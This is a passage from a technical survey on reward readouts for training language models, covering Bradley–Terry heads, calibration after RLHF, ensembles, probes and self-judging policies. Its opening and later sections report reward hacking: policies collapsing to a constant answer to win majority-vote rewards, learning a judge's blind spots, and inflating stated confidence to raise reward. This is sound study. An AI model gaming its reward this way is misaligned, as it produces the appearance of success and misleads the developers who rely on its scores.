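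Longer training runs on majority-vote rewards can collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 solutions per problem. On two sets of problems, majority-vote rewards worked roughly as well as true labels. On the harder DAPO set, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by incoherent text. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the collapsed model kept its reasoning mostly intact but added a wrong, consistent final answer at the end.

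Such failures are common in small models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one tested model, specialised for maths, stayed stable under prolonged training with majority rewards. Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse within their training budget by using only the easiest third of the problems. Another remedy was to stop training early, using a small labelled set to find when performance peaked.

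They also tried using the majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model as labels, which kept training stable and performed about as well as the updated labels at their best. The policy can't change the frozen copy's votes by changing its own answers. A separate judge with fixed weights has the same advantage, although the policy can still learn which wrong answers that judge marks correct.

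## What does a trained reward head measure?

The readouts discussed so far turn a judge's own words or token probabilities into a number. A reward-model head is instead trained on labelled answers to output a number, so what that number means depends on the labels and the training loss.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Most reward-model heads use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items from pairwise comparisons. As Lambert explains, the model gives each item a positive strength, and item i beats item j with probability

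P(i beats j) = strengthᵢ / (strengthᵢ + strengthⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The output of a network can be negative, so developers write the strength as exp(r), where r is the head's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer a labeller chose and the answer the labeller rejected. The loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the counting example, the head gives the right solution B a score of 2.3 and the wrong solution C a score of 1.3. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose B and 1.31 if the labeller chose C. When the head already scores the chosen answer higher, the push to widen the gap is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), so it falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap of 3.

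Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so a constant added to every score for that prompt cancels out of the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and no amount of comparison data would determine it. A second head that is identical to the first, except that it scores every answer to the counting problem 3 points lower, would have the same loss.

| | Score of B | Score of C | σ(score of B) | σ(score of C) | σ(difference) |
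|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Second head | −0.7 | −1.7 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Both heads fit the comparisons equally well, and both predict that people will prefer B to C 73% of the time. But the logistic of B's score is 0.91 for one head and 0.33 for the other. This logistic is the probability that people would prefer B to an imaginary answer with a score of zero. The training data don't show how good that answer is, so the logistic can't be read as the probability that B is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer for uses that need a probability, but a single map such as Platt scaling can't remove constants that differ between prompts. GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group's mean.

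Even with the constant fixed, the head would measure preference rather than correctness. Solutions C and D are both wrong, but they score 1.3 and −0.9, so the head predicts that people will prefer C over D 90% of the time.

Differences between scores can be well calibrated as preference probabilities, because the loss is the logarithmic scoring rule. In *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich trained several kinds of reward model on small Qwen3 models and found ECEs below 0.1 on RewardBench, though they had chosen the training settings partly for low ECE. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference can end up as the same hard label, which damages calibration. This happens when a dataset keeps only the majority verdict. If it keeps each labeller's vote, the head can still learn that people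 were split.

Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. If the log-odds are 1 for the first answer over the second and 2 for the second over the third, Bradley–Terry scores imply log-odds of 3 for the first over the third. That means −3 for the third over the first, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that scores can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly only if this holds for every cycle. If people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, all three log-odds are positive, so the head's scores can only approximate them.

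### Heads trained on correctness labels

A head can have the same architecture and learn from labels of "correct" and "incorrect" instead. Lambert calls this an outcome reward model. For a score w and a label c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

−c · log σ(w) − (1 − c) · log(1 − σ(w))

This loss depends on the score itself. Lowering B's score from 2.3 to −0.7 would raise the loss on B from 0.10 to 1.10, so training sets the constant that comparisons do not determine. The loss is again the logarithmic scoring rule, and σ(w) estimates the probability that the answer is right. As with the trained verifiers described earlier, the estimate assumes that right answers are about as common as they were in the training data.

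Many outcome reward models make a prediction at every token. For training, developers copy the solution's label onto each of its tokens. They later combine the predictions, for example by averaging the scores and applying σ to the average. The label usually depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches 400 through two errors that cancel counts as correct. Process reward models address this by training on a label for each reasoning step, but these labels cost more to collect.

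### Probes on a frozen judge

A probe is the smallest version of a correctness head, because training it leaves the judge's weights unchanged. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give some evidence on why such a small addition can work. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer would be right, then removed the least important inputs. The probes worked about as well with fewer than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates. At the end of an answer, their AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8.

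Researchers at Meta tested probes on judges in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. The judge compared two responses, reasoned in writing, mentioned any doubts and gave a verdict. A single linear layer then read the hidden state at the last token, taken from a middle layer of the network, and predicted whether the verdict was right. The researchers trained it with the Brier score on 4,000 labelled comparisons, half about correctness and half about human preference. For comparison, they asked the judge for its confidence from 0 to 100, and they also sampled ten verdicts and used the majority's share of the votes. These are the ECEs for two of the eight judges:

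| Test set | Judge | Stated confidence | Ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE Correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Preference | Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| PPE Preference | Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
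| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probes were trained on other comparisons from the two PPE sets, but on none from JudgeBench or RewardBench. They were usually the best calibrated on the PPE sets and JudgeBench, and needed about a tenth of the computation of ten votes. On RewardBench they did worse than both alternatives. The Qwen judge was right 94% of the time there, so its stated confidence, which is nearly always high, fit its accuracy. The probe's confidence was too low because it had been trained on harder comparisons. A policy that improves during training could cause the same error, because its answers would be right more often than those the probe was trained on.

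The probe improved discrimination much less than calibration. On JudgeBench, the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones rose from 0.69 with stated confidence to 0.71 with the probe for Qwen 32B, and stayed at 0.58 for Llama 70B. Platt scaling fitted to the stated confidence with the same 4,000 labels might have achieved much of the improvement in ECE, but the researchers did not include that comparison. The case for using the probe as a reward that ranks answers to one prompt is therefore weaker than the ECEs suggest.

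The choice of loss also affected the probes' calibration. With Llama 70B on PPE Correctness, the ECE was 0.037 with the Brier score and 0.150 with cross-entropy. On RewardBench, cross-entropy gave the lower ECE, 0.065 against 0.120. Both losses are strictly proper, so they would lead to the same probabilities given unlimited data and a flexible enough probe.

As with stated confidence, a program has to combine the probe's output with the verdict. The judge still has to write its reasoning, which an ordinary reward-model head doesn't require.

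### Ensembles and the size of a penalty

A Bradley–Terry score of 2.3 doesn't show whether the head was trained on thousands of similar answers or none. Developers can estimate this by training an ensemble, a set of heads with different random starting weights, and computing the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The heads should give similar scores where the training data determine the score, but their scores may differ elsewhere.

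The free constant can inflate the standard deviation across heads. If one head scores every answer 4 points higher than another, the standard deviation is 2.8 on every answer even though the two heads agree on every comparison. The ETH Zurich researchers therefore add a term to the loss that keeps each pair's scores centred on zero. With a group of answers to the same prompt, a program could also subtract each head's average from its scores before calculating the standard deviation.

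The reward can be the ensemble's mean, its minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula:

reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β) over the heads)

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes mean − variance/(2β). In an invented example with ten heads, eight give the disputed answer a score of 2 and two give it −1. All ten give the undisputed answer a score of 1.

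| Rule | Disputed answer | Undisputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance (β = 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Full formula with β = 1 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean favours the disputed answer, and the other rules favour the undisputed one. The variance penalty can also be too large. At β = 0.1 it gives the disputed answer −6.6, far below the lowest score from any head, while the full formula gives −0.84. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty by default, but note that the two need not match. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, where the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five heads, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

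A penalty is useful only if the spread tracks how wrong the scores are. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of small trainable additions to every layer, random dropout of units, and a single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty. The Bayesian head needs only one pass through the network, and its uncertainty depends on how well the training comparisons cover the answer's hidden state. No method was best in every case, and the model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. These tests used fixed answers, and a policy can still learn to exploit errors that the members of an ensemble share.

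### Heads that output a distribution

People may also disagree about an answer, and more data would not remove that uncertainty. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains heads to predict the distribution of ratings. Each head estimates one quantile, such as the rating that 90% of ratings fall below. For that quantile, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Dorka fitted 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. A small network then weights the attributes according to the prompt and combines their distributions into one.

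The simplest reward from this distribution is its mean. Dorka also tried the average of −exp(−λr), which penalises answers that might get very low ratings. This average ranks answers in the same order as the formula from Hahami and colleagues with β = 1/λ. In a comparison of two training runs, the policy trained on this average ended with higher values for the lowest quantiles and about the same mean reward. The same reward model supplied both the reward and these measurements, so the results don't show whether people would have found fewer bad answers. The method also needs ratings of single answers, which are scarcer than comparisons between answers.

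*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gets a distribution from comparisons. The model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities of the digit tokens, so it needs no new head. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sum over ratings i of P(chosen = i) × P(rejected < i)

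The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the continuous version where each answer's quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve of fixed shape. The reward is the probability-weighted mean rating, as for an untrained judge. Using the most likely rating instead lowered benchmark performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties. However, the mean can rank answers differently from the pairwise comparisons used in training. An answer that gets an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4 beats a certain 7 in 60% of draws, but its mean is 6.

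Comparisons only push chosen answers up and rejected ones down, so even on a scale with fixed ends the ratings have no absolute meaning. The researchers therefore added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", and trained the model to rate these answers 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. On RewardBench, with the ratings grouped into these three levels, the ECE was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the labels added. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also uses graded labels, but learns thresholds that divide a continuous score into ordered levels.

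### Sending uncertain comparisons to a judge

An uncertainty estimate can also determine when to use an evaluator that needs more compute. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They argue that the uncertainty of a single Bradley–Terry score is poorly defined because of the free constant. Their reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, takes two answers together and outputs the log-odds that the first is better, which has no free constant. Its final layer also estimates how far the pair lies from the training data. If this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1 to judge which answer is better.

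The threshold excludes uncertainty from close calls, because a better judge can't settle a comparison on which people are divided. An answer's advantage is its average log-odds against the other answers in the group. The judge gives only a win, a loss or a tie, so the program replaces a win with a fixed probability near 1. If that probability were 0.99, a win would count as log-odds of 4.6, more than four times the head's gap between B and C. The developer's choice of this value affects how strongly the judge's verdicts influence the policy.

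On fixed comparisons, choosing the uncertain pairs worked better than choosing the same number at random:

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone reached 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, and the judge alone reached 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. Routing fewer than half of the pairs to the judge achieved most of its improvement over the reward model on both benchmarks.

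The effect on a trained policy was much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, the win rate was 28.1% after training with the reward model alone and 29.8% after sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge. Sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. In another run, sending 6.4% of pairs to the judge at random lowered the win rate to 26.5%, even though the judge was more accurate than the reward model. Differences of one or two points may therefore be noise, and the evidence that using the judge improves policies is weaker than the evidence that it improves rankings.

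### What the head takes from its labels

An ordinary reward-model head scores an answer in one forward pass, without generating text. Its scores are continuous and rarely tie, so it can distinguish between two answers that a judge would both rate 8 out of 10. But developers have to collect labels to train it, and the head learns the labellers' habits along with their judgements.

Suppose careful labellers would prefer the better of two answers with log-odds of 1, but labellers who skim favour a familiar format, which shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the worse answer. A head trained on the skimmers' labels learns log-odds of −1 and ranks the worse answer higher. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, so a good fit to the comparisons does not rule it out. Heads in an ensemble would also tend to agree on the wrong ranking, since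 they learn from the same labels.

According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if most preferred answers in the training data are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward detail and politeness everywhere, even on prompts where they make no sense. The hard part of RM-Bench tests for this with pairs of answers that differ slightly in content and have misleading differences in style. Xu, Lu and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of its size, was right on 46.6% of these pairs, worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 was right on 78.9%.

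## How does finetuning change each readout?

Training affects every readout, not only the reward-model head. Developers have usually finetuned a language model on human preferences, to make it a better assistant, before it judges anything. They may then finetune it again on verdicts. In some recent systems the policy acts as its own judge, so the evaluator's weights change throughout the training run.

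### Calibration before and after RLHF

Pretrained models often give well-calibrated probabilities to single answer tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows this for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The pretrained model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often those answers were correct. Post-training, which included RLHF, made the match much worse.

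Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already seen the same damage in an RLHF policy and largely repaired it with a temperature of 2.5, which divides every logit by 2.5. In the counting example, this would shrink the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits from 3.5 to 1.4 and lower the answer-token probability from 0.97 to 0.80. This is Platt scaling with a = 0.4 and b = 0, so the ranking of answers stays the same. The same temperature worked on several tasks, but Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that a temperature might not repair the damage from more intensive training.

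Later work found that one temperature is often not enough. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a single temperature lowered the calibration error of a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) from 0.195 to 0.113, while further finetuning for calibration lowered it to 0.024. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues predicted a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

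### Why preference training sharpens probabilities

Suppose a model answers a type of yes-or-no question for which "Yes" is right 60% of the time, and it can't tell the questions apart. Its pretrained probability of "Yes" is 0.60, which is calibrated. After training to the optimum, the probability depends on the objective. Below, q = 0.6 and β is the strength of the pull towards the pretrained model.

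| Objective | Change in the log-odds of "Yes" | Final P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the right answer | none | 0.60 |
| Reward of 1 for a right answer, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | + (2q − 1)/β = 2.0 | 0.92 |
| DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, β = 0.1 | + logit(q)/β = 4.1 | 0.99 |
| Reward of 1 for a right answer, no penalty | unlimited | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic scoring rule, so if "Yes" has a 0.60 chance of being correct, 0.60 is already the best report. Under the correctness reward, a model that says "Yes" with probability p gets an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. Only the KL penalty makes a lower p optimal. Real runs may stop short of these optima, and RLHF rewards what raters prefer instead of what is right, but it pushes the model towards the favoured answer in the same way.

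The calculation also suggests why a single temperature can work. Dividing the log-odds by 6 would return the 0.92 in the second row to 0.60. For questions where "Yes" is right 90% of the time, it would give about 0.85, which is close to the correct 0.90. For DPO, a temperature of 11 would reverse the change exactly. DPO also preserves another readout, because it fits β times the change in log-odds to the preference data. Applying σ to that quantity still gives 0.60, so a developer who has kept the original model can recover the probability.

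*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the cross-entropy argument to whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its top answers would reduce its training loss. Pretraining should make that change as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will probably give. The argument doesn't cover RLHF, DPO or correctness rewards.

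Their experiments measured a model's confidence as the agreement among 50 sampled answers, across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, calibration remained fairly good after supervised finetuning but became much worse after DPO.

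Written reasoning worsened calibration even in pretrained models. On maths problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples gave other answers, so the level of agreement understated how likely that answer was to be right. A reasoning judge's vote frequency could understate the chance that its verdict is right in the same way.

Supervised finetuning can also harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration, possibly because cross-entropy calibrates a model to its training text. If another model wrote that text and made mistakes, the finetuned model can match the text perfectly and still be overconfident about the facts.

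### Stated confidence after RLHF

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether stated confidence holds up better than the model's own probabilities. They gave five chat models questions on trivia, science and common misconceptions. Most of the models' APIs returned no token probabilities, so they estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples. Their well-known result is therefore mainly a comparison of stated confidence with agreement among samples. These are the ECEs for two of the models:

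| Model | Test | Agreement among ten answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2 | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2 | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |

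Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, but on the two harder tests most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each. A judge assessing one given answer has only two possible verdicts, so it may gain less from listing alternatives. The advantage didn't extend to ranking. When Tian and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on only the questions it was most confident about, agreement did better than a single stated number for three of the five models on TriviaQA.

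RLHF can also inflate stated confidence through the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had reward models score two copies of the same RewardBench answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 added and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even when labellers had rejected the answer. A policy trained with such a reward model can increase its reward by stating higher confidence.

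Reward models can also penalise hedged wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), OpenAssistant's reward model gave plain statements a score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82 and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. It therefore penalised expressions of certainty too, though less than expressions of doubt. Language models still preferred wording that expressed certainty over wording that expressed doubt at the highest temperatures, so adjusting the temperature doesn't correct wording as it does token probabilities.

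Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One finetunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other keeps the reward model, removes the stated confidence s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from the answer, scores what is left as r, and sets

reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (s − 0.5)

An answer that scores 1 point above average gets a reward of 0.8 if the policy states 0.9 and -0.8 if it states 0.1. This rule is not proper because the reward is linear in the stated value s, so the policy does best by stating 1 when it expects an above-average score and 0 otherwise.

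For Llama3-8B, answering common-sense questions without reasoning, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Standard RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| RLHF with the finetuned reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| RLHF with the adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Both corrections reduced ECE without lowering accuracy, and chat benchmark scores stayed about the same. But in this test, neither made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In other tests, the results on this separation were mixed. When Mistral-7B reasoned through grade-school maths, the finetuned reward model raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60.

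Standard RLHF lowered the ECE in this table, although Leng and colleagues describe its general effect as harmful. For a consistently overconfident model, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That sum was about 0.93 before RLHF and 0.94 after it, so the model's confidence hardly changed while its accuracy rose. ECE can therefore fall after finetuning simply because the model answers more questions correctly.

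### Newer models and reasoning training

Tests on newer models don't support a general preference for stated confidence. In the Qwen reasoning model that Matta and colleagues studied, both stated confidence and the probability of "True" were far worse than agreement among samples. They also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version with additional RLHF, using agreement as the readout. Calibration error improved from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. The comparison used only about 200 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

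Many recent models are also trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with GRPO and tested it on competition maths (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026). Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the overconfidence part of its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that a correctness reward forces all the probability onto one right solution. Their proof shows only that such a policy is one of the optimal ones, since any mixture of right solutions earns the same reward. But the reward also gives the model no incentive to keep the probability spread out.

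Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained the same model with GRPO and got a different result. Averaged over seven sets of maths problems, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.199 while its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6%. Accuracy plus ECE stayed at about 0.91, so again the model probably became more accurate without its average confidence changing much.

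In both experiments, scores covered a narrow range after training. Ma and colleagues found that the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The numbers stated by Fan and colleagues' models were less varied than ten equally common values would be, even after training with rewards for calibration.

After GRPO, the digit probabilities contained more information than the written numbers. Fan and colleagues found that using the expected value over the digits instead of the written number raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 on maths and from 0.753 to 0.833 on code. ECE on maths barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. This readout therefore recovers much of what the written number loses for a reward that has to rank answers, but a developer would still have to calibrate it.

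### Finetuning on verdicts

A judge's most likely verdict depends only on whether its probability of "Yes" is above or below 0.5. Finetuning can therefore improve the verdicts and damage the probabilities, or the reverse. Suppose 60% of the answers in some group are right and the judge gives all of them the same probability:

| P(Yes) | Verdict | Accuracy of verdicts | Calibration gap | Expected logarithmic loss |
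|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | No | 40% | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 60% | 0.35 | 1.23 |

Moving this judge from 0.45 to 0.95 makes its verdicts more accurate but more than doubles the calibration gap, which a developer who checks only the verdicts would miss.

With plenty of fresh labels, cross-entropy training would settle the judge's probability at 0.60. With repeated passes over a small set, though, the judge can memorise the labels, and its loss on them keeps falling as its probabilities approach 0 and 1. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports 90% accuracy but poor calibration from a supervised loss alone, and nearly perfect calibration but 25% accuracy, equivalent to guessing, from a loss based only on ECE. The Brier score is a proper loss like cross-entropy, but rewards for correct verdicts and DPO on pairs of verdicts both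 sharpen the probabilities, as the earlier calculation shows.

The choice of which tokens the loss covers also matters. If the training text contains a critique followed by a verdict, most of the loss comes from the critique, which almost determines the verdict, so training teaches the judge little about expressing uncertainty. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) applies the supervised loss only to the confidence score, with an optional penalty that keeps the rest of the output close to the original model's. This improved ECE on reasoning tasks, but the model was rating its own answers.

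The range of labels can also matter. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trains a model to predict the scores a separate judge would give, and balances the training examples across those scores. The untrained model was worst at predicting very high and very low scores, while the trained model did well over the whole range. The judge's score was among the trained model's five most probable score tokens in 88% of cases on one benchmark and 91% on another. "Calibration" here means agreement with the judge, so the model would also learn the judge's mistakes.

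Fan and colleagues train a token probability directly. They reserve two otherwise unused tokens, take the relative probability of one of them as the confidence, and minimise its squared error during reinforcement learning. This probability is differentiable with respect to the model's weights, so training can adjust it precisely, whereas a written number provides only a reward for whichever number the model sampled. In one run on maths, the two-token readout had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93.

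Their training target would need changing for an evaluator. It is the average of two numbers: whether the answer is right, and the share of right answers in its group. With groups of eight, the best possible score is

0.56 × (chance that this answer is right) + 0.44 × (policy's accuracy on the question)

If two answers to the same question had true chances of 0.9 and 0.3 of being correct, their scores would differ by 0.34 instead of 0.60. This makes training more stable, but it shrinks the differences that a GRPO reward depends on. Training on each answer's own correctness would avoid the shrinkage.

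Finetuning a judge doesn't seem to remove the information that a probe needs. *Calibrating LLM Judges* also tested J1, a family of models finetuned for judging, and the probes were again better calibrated than stated confidence or repeated votes. A developer would still have to fit a new probe after finetuning, because the hidden states change.

### When the policy judges itself

In a self-rewarding system, the policy writes several answers, scores them with a judge prompt and trains on the scores. The updated model then judges the next batch, in the hope that the judge improves along with the policy. OpenAI used a limited version for GPT-4, where GPT-4 classifiers used a rubric to reward the policy for refusing harmful requests.

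Agnihotri and Kapoor describe three more recent examples. DeepSeek-V4 replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, acting as a rubric-guided judge. Kimi K2 gets part of its reward by comparing its own answers in pairs against a rubric. Its successor, Kimi K3, uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks the answers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the developers haven't reported whether any of these judges gives calibrated scores, and the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

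The evidence on how such a judge drifts is therefore indirect. In ordinary GRPO, the gradient passes through the answers and not through the scores, so training doesn't directly push the judge to be generous, but updates to the shared weights still change it as a side effect. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that its scores are likely to vary less. The fall in variance they measured cuts the standard deviation of the scores by more than half, so a reward based on such scores would give the policy a weaker or noisier signal. Training on the policy's own majority answers is another warning, because it collapsed without a frozen copy.

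A developer can separate drift in the judge from improvement in the answers by keeping a copy of the starting model. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 during training, and the saved copy gives the new answers an average of 0.68. By the copy's standards, better answers account for 0.08 of the rise, and the change in the judge accounts for the other 0.12. This calculation needs no labels, but it can't show whether the judge has become too lenient or has learned to recognise good answers that it used to reject.

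Labelled data can settle that question. The developer holds out some prompts from training, each with several right and wrong answers, then has the current judge score the answers at regular intervals and refits Platt scaling each time. If the judge has become more lenient, the fitted b falls, and if its scores have become too extreme, the fitted a falls. The new values of a and b can also be used to correct the reward. A fall in AUROC among answers to the same prompt is more serious, because no rescaling can restore the ranking.

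Agnihotri and Kapoor's trained readout needed only about 100 labels to reach its best quality, but that is few for detecting drift. Accuracy measured on 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.05, so a calibration gap below 0.1 could easily be chance. Rescoring the same answers makes changes in the judge easier to see, but it doesn't show how the judge handles kinds of answer that the policy has recently learned to write. People or an answer checker have to label fresh samples from the run to measure that.

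Some methods keep training the evaluator against known outcomes throughout finetuning. Fan and colleagues describe LaSeR, which trains a score at the policy's last token to match an answer checker's reward and also uses that score to update the policy. This requires tasks with checkable answers, but developers mainly need judges for tasks without them. Mixing both kinds of task in one run could keep the readout tied to known outcomes on the checkable tasks, though good calibration on maths problems would not guarantee the same on essays.

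## What happens when the same evaluator is read in different ways?

An ideal test of readouts would take one frozen evaluator, turn its assessments into rewards in several ways, and give each method the same labels. It would then train several copies of the same policy on each reward and use an independent grader to compare the results. Several studies from 2026 carry out parts of this test.

### Three readouts of small rubric judges

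Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three readouts on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, and assesses whether the answer satisfies the criterion. The reward combines the scores for all the criteria:

reward = sum over criteria of (weight × score) / sum of the weights

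Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the judge writes the verdicts 1, 1 and 0, the reward is 8/10 = 0.80. If a probability readout gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the reward is 6.9/10 = 0.69.

The generated verdict comes from prompting the judge for a 1 or a 0 without any explanation. The answer-token readout normalises over "Yes" and "No". The probe is a linear layer on the judge's hidden state at the last token, and Xie and colleagues trained it on verdicts from GPT-4o. They also treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct in the test, which covered 4,518 decisions about answers to 300 held-out science questions.

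Their main measure on this test was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "satisfied" and "not satisfied". A label's F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with what share of the true cases it finds. A judge that approves everything gets an F1 of 0 on "not satisfied", so its macro-F1 can't be above 0.5.

| Judge size | Generated verdict | Answer-token probability | Probe |
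|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

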